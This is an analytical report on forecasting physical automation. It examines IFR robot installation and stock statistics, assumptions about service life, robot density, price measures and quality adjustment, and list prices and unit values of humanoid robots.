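# Forecasting physical automation from robot costs and adoption records

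## What a forecast of physical automation must specify

Physical automation is the transfer of manual tasks from people to machines. Factories have used robots for this for decades, and had about 5 million in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association (IFR, 2026). To predict how much further the transfer will go, and how soon, forecasters often start with the price of a robot. They argue that because the price is falling, robots will soon undercut human wages, and employers will then replace their manual workers.

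That may turn out to be right, but several steps separate a cheaper robot from the loss of a job, and forecasters have good records for only some of them. The kind of robot being forecast also matters, because the word "robot" covers machines that have very little in common.

### Kinds of robot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with some degree of autonomy that moves about, handles objects or positions them. The most familiar kind in industry is an arm fixed in one place that welds, paints or stacks. It meets ISO's definition of an industrial robot, which is a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes (directions in which it can move independently), for use in industrial automation.

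An autonomous mobile robot is a wheeled machine, usually without an arm, that carries loads around a warehouse or factory. It finds its own way, unlike the older automated guided vehicle, which follows markers or outside commands along a set path. *World Robotics*, IFR's yearly statistical report, treats the name as a marketing term and counts these machines as service robots, meaning robots that do useful tasks for people or equipment.

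A mobile manipulator is a robot arm mounted on a mobile platform. The IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot, in line with a note in the vocabulary standard of ISO (2021). A warehouse that buys one mobile manipulator therefore adds one unit to each category, and a forecaster who sums the two categories counts the machine twice.

A humanoid robot copies the human body plan, which is appealing because buildings and tools already suit human bodies. But Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) reports average selling prices as high as $200,000 in 2024 and notes that other robots do much material handling and repetitive assembly more effectively. IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) expects humanoids to complement existing types of robot and leaves open whether mass adoption will happen. A general-purpose robot, meaning one that can do many manual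 tasks without task-specific engineering, need not be humanoid and might be a pair of arms on wheels. A humanoid that can only move one kind of crate is not general-purpose.

Production volumes vary widely by type of robot. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids, 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. Most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners. A claim that robot production has doubled is therefore unclear unless it specifies the type of robot.

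Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts through a physical machine. A conventional robot arm lacks it and repeats a programmed path, so it misses a part that lies a few centimetres from where the programmer expected it. With embodied AI, the machine can look for the part and adjust its movement, which is why *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) associates it with less structured settings. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it at the intersection of conventional robots and AI agents, though they concede that the term is partly marketing. Much of the recent work uses vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movement commands much as a chatbot produces words. This matters for forecasting because better software can widen the range of tasks a robot does and cut the cost of programming it without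 changing its purchase price.

### Four things a forecast can be about

A forecast may concern the number of robots sold in a year, the number in use, the share of tasks that robots do, or the human work that robots displace. Displaced work is human work no longer needed because of robots, whether employers cut jobs or don't hire. People often switch between these four quantities, usually from sales to displacement.

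A hypothetical factory shows how differently these measures can change. In the first year it has 20 robots, which do a tenth of its 4,000 human-equivalent hours of manual work a week (one such hour is the work a person would do in an hour). In the second year it buys 15 robots and scraps 10 old ones. Its costs fall, it lowers its prices, and new orders raise the total manual work to 4,500 hours a week.

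| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots bought | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Robots in use at year's end | 20 | 25 | +25% |
| Share of manual work done by robots | 10% | 12% | +20% |
| Hours a week worked by people | 3,600 | 3,960 | +10% |
| Human hours a week displaced | 400 | 40 | −90% |

The last row depends on what would have happened without robots. Without them, the factory would have kept only its old orders, and people would have worked 4,000 hours a week in both years. In year 2 they work 3,960, so the robots displace 40 hours, about one full-time job, down from ten in year 1. Now suppose the new orders came from a booming market and would have arrived anyway. People would then have worked 4,500 hours without robots, so displacement is 540 hours, 35% more than in year 1. The payroll is identical in both cases, so someone who forecast the robot purchases perfectly could still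 get the direction of displacement wrong, and couldn't find the error by counting workers.

### From cost to displacement

The chain that connects a price to displaced work starts with the purchase price. Adding tooling, safety equipment, programming and integration gives the installed cost. The next step is the cost per human-equivalent hour, which in its simplest form is

(installed cost per year of life + yearly running cost) ÷ (scheduled hours × availability × speed relative to a person),

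where availability is the share of scheduled time in which the machine is able to work. That figure is what a buyer can compare with a wage, but only for the tasks the robot can do at acceptable speed and quality. The share of a job's working time that such tasks take up is the task coverage. Cost and coverage together shape adoption, though *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives equal weight to product demand, liability, regulation, worker acceptance and the expense of reorganising a workplace. Adoption then leads to displacement, by the uncertain route that the invented factory took.

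Adoption has the best records. The IFR collects data on robot installations and estimates how many robots are in use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* describes survey questions, new in 2018, about how many robots manufacturing plants run, how many they bought and what they spent on robotic equipment. Purchase prices are also fairly easy to find, but harder to compare over time.

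The middle of the chain is mostly assumption. Three estimates of what a humanoid's labour will cost assume different working lives. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years, or about 26,000 hours. Seba, Dorr and Libby, in *Near-zero cost labor*, use roughly 20,000 hours, a figure they wrote down before there was any significant deployment to measure. *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026), by RethinkX, the think tank that also published Seba and colleagues, uses 22 hours a day for five years, or about 40,000 hours. For a $10,000 robot, the hardware would cost 38, 50 or 25 cents an hour respectively, so the assumed working life alone changes the hourly cost by a factor of two.

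These sums also treat an hour of robot time as an hour of human work, but a robot can do much less in an hour than a person. Voigt and Haddadin (2026), in *Models Matter*, timed a robot arm on industrial assembly and projected that two arms in continuous operation would do 150–200% of a person's daily output, or 75–100% per arm. If continuous operation means 24 hours a day and the person works eight, an hour of one arm's time equals a quarter to a third of a human-equivalent hour.

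Task coverage is harder still to specify, because price lists and sales reports don't include it. Forecasters often just assume that the robot can do the job. Researchers have studied displacement at length and disagree about it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites one study, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which more robots meant fewer jobs, and another, by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, in which cheaper robots raised employment in the industries that adopted them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau’s 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) found that adopting robotics or AI had little effect on how many workers businesses employed. That survey result relies on businesses' own reports, and it doesn't account for rivals they may have outcompeted or what they would have done without the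 technology.

### Three views of what sets the pace

People who forecast physical automation tend to agree that every link in the chain matters. They disagree about which one is holding things up.

Some forecasters think cost determines how quickly robots are adopted. Seba and colleagues estimate that the labour of early humanoids will cost $2 to $10 an hour and expect at least a tenfold improvement every eight years. RethinkX projects less than $1 an hour before 2035. The mechanism is the experience curve, a tendency for unit cost to fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, as it did for solar panels. Seba and colleagues argue from past disruptions that once a product becomes overwhelmingly competitive, virtually all users adopt it within 15 years of its launch. A robot doesn't have to match a person at everything to be competitive, because an employer could accept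 a slow one at 50 cents an hour.

I would not dismiss this argument because its numbers sound extreme, since solar panels did get that cheap. Its weak point is task coverage.

A low hourly cost helps only where the robot can do the work. Denain and Rivière judge that most of today's humanoids can do little useful work, so buyers want them mainly for research or marketing. Todd, whose arithmetic resembles RethinkX's, states that the enormous demand in his scenario depends on robots that can truly substitute for people.

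Others therefore think that capability and integration determine the pace. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs another twenty or more to spread, hardware needs longer, and reshaping an economy takes over fifty years of deployment at scale. Brooks heard a talk about a self-driving car near Munich in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Brooks and Seba and colleagues each chose their own examples, and they disagree partly about when to start counting. Seba and colleagues count from a product's launch, while the Munich car was research.

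Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, argues that robots lack the training data that language models had. According to a talk abstract from NYU, the 100,000-year figure comes from converting the words and images used to train a large vision-language model into time. Goldberg proposes engineering robots well enough to be worth using in real businesses, where they can collect data as they work. Their capability would then depend on how fast they are deployed. Voigt and Haddadin tested robots on 22 insertion tasks, such as fitting plugs and keys with less than a millimetre to spare. Learning by trial and error succeeded 46% of the time at best. A method with built-in knowledge of the robot's mechanics, contact forces and the stages of insertion succeeded every time when given the target's position, and it learned each task in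 under an hour. These results support the claim that general learning methods still struggle with fine assembly, but they also suggest that engineering around the problem need not take decades.

Many businesses see no use for robots at any price offered to them so far. In a 2022 survey by the Government of Canada, 2.0% of enterprises had adopted robotics and 94.7% called it irrelevant to their business. They were judging the robots of 2022, and a working general-purpose robot could change their answers.

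The production view assumes that robots become able to do most manual tasks. Demand would then be close to unlimited, and the number of robots would depend on how fast factories could build them. Denain and Rivière find that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China at the fastest and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. Current output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

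Todd estimates, much more roughly, that production could reach about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. The world's car factories make some 135 billion kilograms of vehicles annually. If they were converted to make robots at 50% efficiency, and each robot weighed 80 kilograms, they would produce roughly 840 million a year. This estimate differs so widely from Denain and Rivière's mainly because Todd counts weight and they count parts. Parts seem the better guide for the first few years, since car plants have no spare stock of robot gears, and Todd himself acknowledges that some component could become the bottleneck.

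These views can all be true at different times, but they predict different records. If cost is the obstacle, sales for productive use should rise as prices fall, even if what robots can do changes little. If capability is the obstacle, cheaper robots will mostly go to laboratories and showrooms until coverage improves. If production is the obstacle, waiting lists should be long and prices should stop falling.

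### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast that anyone can check specifies a quantity, a place, a sector, a date, a probability and the source that will settle it. If any of these is missing, people may never agree on who was right. For example, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus who were predicting whether Tesla would mass-produce humanoid robots ended up arguing over whether a thousand robots counts as mass production.

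Another Metaculus question, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), is better specified. It covers units sold worldwide for domestic tasks before 2031, and the forecasters' estimate was 3.47 million. However, the page schedules resolution for the end of 2029, a year before the period ends. A third question is whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. The Metaculus forecast was 74% in mid-2026, and the factors listed as raising the chance included uncertainty about the resolution criteria. Some of the 74% therefore reflects how the question might be interpreted, and the forecast doesn't cover whether anyone will lose work.

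A complete forecast might, for example, give a 70% probability that the IFR's *World Robotics* report published in 2029 will show more than 750,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2028, across all industries. These numbers are only illustrative. The probability matters because refuting 70% forecasts takes a long run of misses, not just one.

The meaning of a term can also change after a forecast is made. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, by Brooks, describes this problem with the word "driverless". Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff help when the cars get stuck. Brooks had meant cars that needed no such help, and decided to relax the test. For robots at work, a forecaster can avoid this problem by stating how many human interventions per hour still count as automation. It also helps to date demonstrations and products separately.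 Brooks does this for a robot that can get around almost any American home, predicting no laboratory demonstration before 2026, no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also predicts that robot dexterity will remain "pathetic" beside human hands beyond 2036, but gives no way to measure dexterity.

Displacement is the hardest of the four quantities to specify this way. Surveys cannot measure it directly because it is a comparison with what would have happened without the robots. A forecaster has to name an observable proxy, such as the hours people work per parcel shipped, and say in advance how to account for changes in demand.

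## Reading the record of robot installations

Most forecasts of robot adoption and most academic studies of robots and jobs start from the IFR's *World Robotics*. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) examines its database, which goes back to 1993, and stresses that the IFR compiles it for the robot industry and that use by researchers has always been secondary. This explains some of its oddities, such as industry classes that separate metal, rubber, glass and electronic car parts but put most of the service sector in a single class.

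### How the IFR counts

*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) describes how the IFR collects its data. Robot makers report how many robots they supplied that year, by country, customer industry and application, such as arc welding or packing. The IFR uses figures from national robotics associations to check these reports and to fill in for companies that don't report. IFR members have to take part. Other suppliers can choose to, and participants get the statistics for free (IFR, 2026). Jurkat and colleagues put the coverage at more than 90% of the world market.

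All of this information comes from the people who sell robots. The IFR doesn't ask the factories that bought the robots whether or how they use them.

The IFR prefers to count a robot when it is installed at the customer's site, but it also accepts shipments, because that is often what makers can report. A shipped robot may be counted in the wrong country if a dealer re-exports it without telling the maker. It may also be counted in the year before it starts work, for example if it leaves the factory in November and is held over the winter by a system integrator, a firm that builds robots into complete production cells. Such errors matter little over a decade, but they can blur the timing of a boom or a slump.

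The industrial count also leaves out what the IFR calls dedicated machines, which are built for a particular machine that controls them. Müller's examples include automated storage and retrieval systems, equipment that loads machine tools, and machines that assemble circuit boards. A company could automate a lot of manual work with these without adding to the robot statistics.

### The stock is a calculation

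Nobody counts the robots in use. Outside Japan, the IFR assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years and then leaves service at once. The operational stock is therefore the sum of the last 12 years of installations, and each year's figure follows from the one before:

stock in 2025 = stock in 2024 + installations in 2025 − installations in 2013.

About 4.66 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide at the end of 2024, according to Inzonex's *Industrial robot installations worldwide*, which reproduces IFR totals. Adding the just over 600,000 robots installed in 2025 and subtracting the 178,000 installed in 2013, which were old enough to drop out of the count, gives 5.08 million. This matches the 5 million robots and 9% growth in IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The stock would have grown by nearly 8% even if installations hadn't risen, because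 so few robots dropped out. The IFR's announcement instead attributes the growth to an 11% jump in installations.

Japan's robotics association supplies its own figure for the robot stock, which Jurkat and colleagues describe as roughly the sum of ten years of installations, so it isn't a direct count of robots either.

The evidence for a 12-year life is thin. A pilot study of major robot makers in 2000 suggested that the average might be closer to 15 years. German and US tax rules write robots off over five or six years, though Müller thinks robots last longer in practice. The table shows how the world stock changes if robots are assumed to last 8 or 15 years instead of 12. It ignores Japan's separate method. The 8-year figure also assumes 370,000 installations in each of 2016 and 2017, the annual average that the reported stock implies for 2016 to 2020.

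| Assumed service life | Stock at end of 2025 | Difference from IFR rule | Eventual stock if installations stay at 600,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 3.9 million | −24% | 4.8 million |
| 12 years (IFR) | 5.1 million | | 7.2 million |
| 15 years | 5.6 million | +10% | 9.0 million |

The assumed service life affects a forecast more than today's figure, since the gap between the estimates for the shortest and longest lives grows from 1.7 million robots to 4.2 million. It matters most for a forecast that depends on low-cost robots. Müller expects these to last less than five years, so as they take a larger share of sales, the 12-year rule will increasingly overstate how many robots are still working.

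Economists often replace the rule with steady depreciation, in which a fixed share of the stock disappears each year. Jurkat and colleagues write this as

*R*ₜ = (1 − δ)*R*ₜ₋₁ + *I*ₜ,

where *R* is the stock, *I* is installations and δ is the depreciation rate. Studies commonly try rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, and 5% follows the IFR's stock most closely. In 2025 the IFR's rule retired just under 4% of the previous year's stock. A 10% rate applied to the same starting stock would have cut its growth from 9% to about 3%.

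### Installations in 2025

Installations are a better guide than the stock to what is happening now, because they don't depend on an assumed service life.

| | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | just over 600,000 | +11% |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
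| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China accounted for essentially all of the world's growth in robot installations from 2024 to 2025. It installed 295,000 robots in 2024, by the IFR's count, out of about 542,000 worldwide. That leaves about 247,000 for all other countries, and the same subtraction for 2025 gives almost exactly the same number. The 11% rise in the world total is therefore not a sign that factories everywhere are installing robots faster.

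Total installations outside China were flat, but they rose sharply in some markets and fell sharply in others. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports an 11% fall for the European Union, while the United States overtook Japan to become the second-largest market.

A single industry's investment plans often explain a country's result. Brazil's installations rose 38% because its car industry tripled its purchases, probably, the IFR thinks, because Chinese carmakers were building there. China's growth was broader. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports increases of 38% in the car industry, 44% in metal and machinery, and 16% in electronics, which remained the largest buyer. In the United States, the car industry bought slightly fewer robots than in 2024, and IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) attributes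 the recovery to food companies and businesses outside manufacturing. The preliminary US total in that June announcement, 38,000, was revised up by about 500 in September.

World robot installations grew from 81,000 in 2003 to about 600,000 in 2025, or 9.5% a year. At that rate they double roughly every eight years. But the growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Installations fell by almost half in the financial crisis, from 113,000 in 2008 to 60,000 in 2009, and growth from that low to 2025 averaged more than 15% a year. Growth from 2021, when installations had already reached 526,000, averaged only about 3%.

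In its 2016 report, the IFR highlighted growth of 16% a year between 2010 and 2015. Extending that rate for another decade would have given 1.1 million installations in 2025, nearly twice the actual number. Measuring growth between two similar points in the cycle, or reporting it from several starting years, is safer. The IFR's outlook of 806,000 installations in 2029 implies growth of a little under 8% a year.

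### Robot density

Large countries buy more robots because they have more factories. To compare countries, the IFR reports the number of operational robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) gives a world average of 152 for 2025. China, which accounts for well over half of new installations, ranks only 19th by this measure, according to *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, an article in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas.

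Robot density is a poor measure of how automation progresses from year to year. The next table gives the figures as the IFR first published them. The 2023 figures come from the IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024).

| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
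| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |

China's published robot density fell by about two-thirds in 2024 because the IFR switched to updated employment data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, which showed far more manufacturing workers. The IFR reported that density on the new basis rose 17% that year, which implies about 142 for 2023, less than a third of the 470 it had published. The correction also lowered the world average.

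South Korea's fall of 13% in 2025 is suspicious for the same reason. The country has installed about 31,000 robots a year since 2019, so its stock can hardly have shrunk that much. A revision to the employment figures is a more likely explanation. Müller warns that these figures arrive late and often start as estimates.

Density also depends on the assumption that robots retire after 12 years. In the European Union, it rose from 231 to a record 240 in 2025, even though companies bought 11% fewer robots, because purchases still exceeded the assumed retirements. Density can rise, too, when factories lay people off for reasons unrelated to robots. So a rising density doesn't by itself mean that robots are taking over more work.

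### Where the warehouse robots are

These figures all exclude most warehouse vehicles, which the IFR counts as service robots and reports in a separate volume. The industrial series therefore leaves out most warehouse automation.

Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, up 21%. Hospitality robots came second and cleaning robots third. Suppliers also sold 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly household machines.

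The IFR also counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) sold for commercial or professional use beyond research and entertainment. Denain and Rivière estimate that 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025, more than twice as many. The IFR's narrower definition may explain much of the gap.

The service-robot figures are much less reliable than the industrial ones. They cover a sample of 238 suppliers, the sample changes each year, and the IFR does not scale it up to the whole industry. The IFR strongly discourages comparisons between editions. For example, two RoboticsTomorrow articles report its counts of professional service robots sold. *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide* (2024) gives more than 205,000 for 2023. *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025) gives almost 200,000 for 2024 and calls it a 9% increase, although it is lower than the earlier count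 for 2023.

The transport and logistics figures have the same problem. The IFR first reported 102,900 sales for 2024, which would make 117,500 a rise of 14% instead of 21%. The 21% is the better estimate because it presumably compares the same suppliers in both years, but it leaves out any supplier that isn't in the sample.

The IFR records sales, so its data also omit robots that a company builds for itself. Amazon, for example, had more than 200,000 mobile robots in its warehouses by the end of 2019. Jurkat and colleagues point out that those machines would not belong in the industrial statistics anyway. But a survey of service-robot sales would miss them too, so the record of warehouse robots leaves out one of the largest fleets.

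### Faults in the detail

National totals for industrial robots are fairly solid. The trouble starts when someone asks which industries the robots went to.

In the average country between 1993 and 2019, 45% of the robot stock had no industry assigned and 28% had no application assigned. The worldwide shares are lower, at 20% and 7%, because large markets are better documented. In Australia, the share without an industry was 92%. Coverage improved a great deal after 2005, though not everywhere. In Italy, the unassigned share rose from almost nothing to 24% by 2019.

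The IFR also hides any figure based on fewer than four companies, so that competitors can't work out each other's sales. It moves the robots to an "unspecified" class and prints a zero where they had been. In Müller's example, only three companies supplied robots for metal casting, so the data would show no robots in metal casting and some extra ones under unspecified handling. In small markets, the IFR may instead publish the breakdown only for a group of countries. The rule applies to data from 2014 onwards, so an industry can appear to stop buying robots in that year when only the reporting has changed. The rule doesn't apply to stock figures, so the data can show a growing stock with no installations.

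Some series also change what they cover partway through. Japan's figures before 2001 include dedicated machines that later figures leave out. Figures for the United States before 2011 include Canada and Mexico, so joining the two periods produces a false drop.

Finally, the totals count every robot equally, so a small arm that screws caps onto bottles adds as much as a large one that lifts car bodies. Many recent sales are of smaller, cheaper machines, which also pulls down the average price. If buyers are replacing one large robot with several small ones, the count exaggerates the growth in capacity. Jurkat and colleagues raise the possibility that a new robot does work that used to need several old ones, in which case the count understates that growth. We can't tell which effect is larger without data on the robots' size and quality.

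### Checking the count against other records

Jurkat and colleagues checked IFR installations against robot imports in the United Nations' Comtrade database. The value of imports correlated closely with installations (0.81, where 1 is a perfect match), but the number of robots imported did not (0.29). For Malaysia, the customs records show about 34,000 robots a year, against the IFR's 684. In 2015 alone the gap was 437,000 robots, well above the 254,000 that the IFR counted worldwide, so the customs quantities there are clearly wrong. Import data also omit robots that a country makes for itself, which is an increasingly serious problem for China.

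Workplace surveys are more useful because they ask the people who have the robots. Germany's IAB Establishment Panel surveys nearly 16,000 plants a year. According to Jurkat and colleagues, Deng and colleagues used it to calculate robots per 1,000 employees in each industry in 2018, and found a correlation with the IFR's figures of 0.84 across all industries and 0.96 within manufacturing. A survey of 1,115 manufacturers in two Chinese provinces similarly found that firms were most likely to use robots in the industries with the most robots in the IFR data, with a correlation of 0.97.

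This is good evidence that the IFR has the ranking of industries about right, at least in manufacturing. It is weaker evidence that its absolute numbers are right, because two sources can correlate perfectly even if one is always double the other. A few industries with very many robots, such as car making, can also produce a high correlation almost by themselves.

The main advantage of a plant survey is that it identifies which workplaces have robots. Researchers can then follow employment at plants that adopted them and at similar plants that did not, which national totals don't allow. The IAB panel is a sample, however, so it may include few plants with robots in industries where they are rare.

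### Trends, cycles and work

The IFR's installation totals are good enough to settle forecasts of how many industrial robots the world, or a large country, will install in a given year. They also show the long-run trend, slumps such as the one in 2009, and where growth occurred, which in 2025 was China. The faults in the industry data don't affect these totals much.

The record classifies robots by application, which is the closest it comes to identifying their tasks. The largest class is handling materials and tending machines, followed by welding. But a robot in the handling class might do all of a former worker's job or only the ten minutes an hour the worker spent loading a press. The record also omits operating hours, so a robot that runs day and night counts the same as one that stands idle.

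It is even harder to infer from installation figures how many workers robots displaced. By the IFR's own rule, about 178,000 robots were retired in 2025, so some of the 600,000 new ones replaced old robots rather than people. That leaves a net increase of about 420,000. Some of these went into new factories that might never have opened without them, and others may do work that nobody did before. The installation figures also don't show how many hours the robots run. If each of the 420,000 ran for one shift of 2,000 hours a year, they would supply about 840 million robot-hours, and with three shifts they would supply about 2.5 billion.

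## Measuring robot prices and extending the trend

A price forecast needs a starting price and a rate of change. Both depend on what "price" means, and people use the word for at least three things.

A list price is what a maker charges for one model before discounts. It is easy to find but often covers only the basic machine. Unit value is total sales value divided by the number of robots sold. It reflects what buyers paid across all models but isn't adjusted for which models they chose. A quality-adjusted price index is meant to track the price of a robot whose capabilities stay the same. It is the best measure of whether robots are getting cheaper, but most forecasts start from a list price or a unit value.

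### The unit value of an industrial robot

In January 2026 the IFR announced that the market value of industrial robot installations had reached a record $16.7 billion. It didn't specify the year, but it was almost certainly 2024. The latest *World Robotics* at the time covered market value from 2019 to 2024, according to Müller's table of contents, and the IFR didn't publish world totals for 2025 until September 2026. Dividing $16.7 billion by the 542,076 robots installed in 2024 gives about $31,000 per robot.

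The price per robot depends on which year's installations are used. Dividing the same $16.7 billion by the 600,000 robots installed in 2025 would give about $28,000, and a forecaster could mistake the difference for a year of falling prices. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2025* put the market at $16.5 billion a year earlier. If that figure refers to 2023, it works out at $30,500 per robot, so the unit value hardly changed.

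The $31,000 is also partly an estimate. The IFR calculates average prices for China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea, then uses them to estimate the world market value, according to Müller. Those five countries bought 80% of the robots in 2024, so the estimate has a good basis, but exchange rates can change it even if no manufacturer changes its prices. The figure also excludes software and peripherals. Complete systems that include them bring in $50 billion a year, about three times as much as the robots alone, according to the IFR (2025).

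North American buyers pay roughly double the world average for a robot. A3's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026), an announcement from the region's automation trade association, reports orders for 36,766 robots worth $2.25 billion, or $61,000 each. IFR's *North American automation market shattering records in 2017* reports orders for 27,294 robots worth $1.473 billion in the first nine months of that year, or $54,000 each. The average value per robot rose 13% in eight years, but US consumer prices rose about 31%, so robots became about 14% cheaper in real terms. A forecast has to specify whether its prices are adjusted for inflation, because the adjustment changes the direction of this trend.

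### Why the average can fall when no price does

Suppose a factory buys 60 large arms at $50,000 each and 40 small Chinese-made arms at $15,000 each, for an average of $36,000. The next year it buys 40 large arms and 60 small ones at the same prices. The average drops to $29,000, a fall of 19%, though no robot has become cheaper. If both prices had risen by 10%, the average would still have fallen by 11%.

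This composition effect is large because robot prices vary widely. In Japanese sales data, measurement and inspection robots cost about twelve times as much as screw-tightening robots. Chinese manufacturers, whose robots tend to be cheaper, supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, according to the IFR. That is about a third of all robots installed worldwide, so any further gain in their share will lower the world average price.

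The mix of orders can also move a unit value within months. The trade publication I-Connect007 reports that North American companies ordered almost exactly as many robots in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier but spent 6.4% less on them, mainly because carmakers cut their orders. It also reports that orders rose 4.3% in number and 21.3% in value in the second quarter. The unit value rose from $60,000 to almost $70,000 between the two quarters. A trend drawn through either quarter would mostly reflect the purchasing plans of a few car companies.

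### Adjusting for quality in Japan

Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Robot Quality*, tried to separate price from quality for robots in Japan between 1990 and 2018. The Japan Robot Association publishes the sales value and number of robots for each combination of industry and application, such as arc welding in car factories. The researchers divided sales value by number to get 8,266 unit values, then compared these with the Bank of Japan's quality-adjusted price index for industrial robots.

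Their measure of quality is the ratio between the two:

quality per robot = unadjusted price index ÷ quality-adjusted price index.

If the average price paid for a robot falls by 10% but the price of a robot of constant quality falls by only 4%, buyers must have moved to robots that are about 6% worse.

The result depends on how one averages thousands of very uneven prices, so the researchers used three approaches. First, they took means and medians, sometimes excluding extreme price changes. Second, they estimated the trend common to all the categories, which removes the effect of buyers switching between them. Third, they derived a price index from a model of firms that choose robots to minimise their costs. Together, these approaches gave twelve measures of quality.

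All twelve measures show quality improving in the 2000s, by about 1% a year on average, and ten show it declining in the 2010s. The six measures that are less sensitive to extremes and composition fell by an average of 2.9% a year that decade, and the six broader ones by 1.2%. The paper puts the slowdown at about 3 percentage points a year. Its average slowdown for the narrower measures should be about 4 points, because four entries in the table give the 2010s growth rate without subtracting the 2000s rate.

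The Bank of Japan's index fell until about 2010 and then stayed nearly flat, while the average price paid fell faster than before. So Japanese buyers seem to have paid less per robot in the 2010s because they bought simpler robots. If so, anyone who extended the falling average would have been forecasting a change in what people bought.

However, the finding relies heavily on how the Bank of Japan adjusts for quality. In 2008, at least, its statisticians used production costs to do this for nearly half of the general machinery category that includes robots. If a new model costs 5% more to make than the old one, this method treats it as 5% better. It therefore misses software that makes a robot far more useful at no extra production cost, and it can record cheaper parts as a loss of quality. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the bank doesn't disclose which robots it tracks.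 The data are good evidence that the hardware in an average Japanese robot became more basic, but much weaker evidence on whether robots became less useful. They also end before the recent advances in embodied AI.

### What a humanoid costs

The available price data for humanoids are list prices and a few company accounts, with no quality-adjusted index. The cheapest humanoids come from Unitree, a Chinese company that listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in August 2026. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* gives starting prices of 29,900 yuan ($4,300) for the small R1 Air and 85,000 yuan ($12,000) for the mid-sized G1. It puts comparable foreign products at $30,000 to more than $130,000.

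A starting price covers only the bare machine. Fingered hands and the means to program the robot generally cost extra, and many buyers also choose larger models. Unitree's accounts give a better picture of what customers spend. 张 (2026), in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*, reports humanoid revenue of 868 million yuan in 2025. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports sales of 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, about 5,200 of them in 2025. Dividing the 2025 revenue by the 2025 sales gives an average of roughly 166,000 yuan ($24,000) per robot, twice the starting price of a G1. China Daily also mentions shipments of more than 5,500 in 2025, which would lower the average to about $23,000.

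UBTECH, another Chinese maker, sells full-size humanoids to factories and logistics companies. 王 (2026), in *优必选，追上了宇树？*, reports that UBTECH sold 921 of them for 590 million yuan in the first half of 2026, an average of $93,000 each.

| Robot | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air | $4,300 | List price in China, basic machine |
| Unitree G1 | from $12,000 | List price in China, basic machine |
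| 1X NEO, for homes | $20,000 | List price, according to RethinkX |
| Tesla Optimus | $20,000–30,000 | Target; not yet on sale in mid-2026 |
| Unitree, all humanoids, 2025 | about $24,000 | Unit value |
| UBTECH, full-size humanoids, first half of 2026 | about $93,000 | Unit value, mainly industrial buyers |

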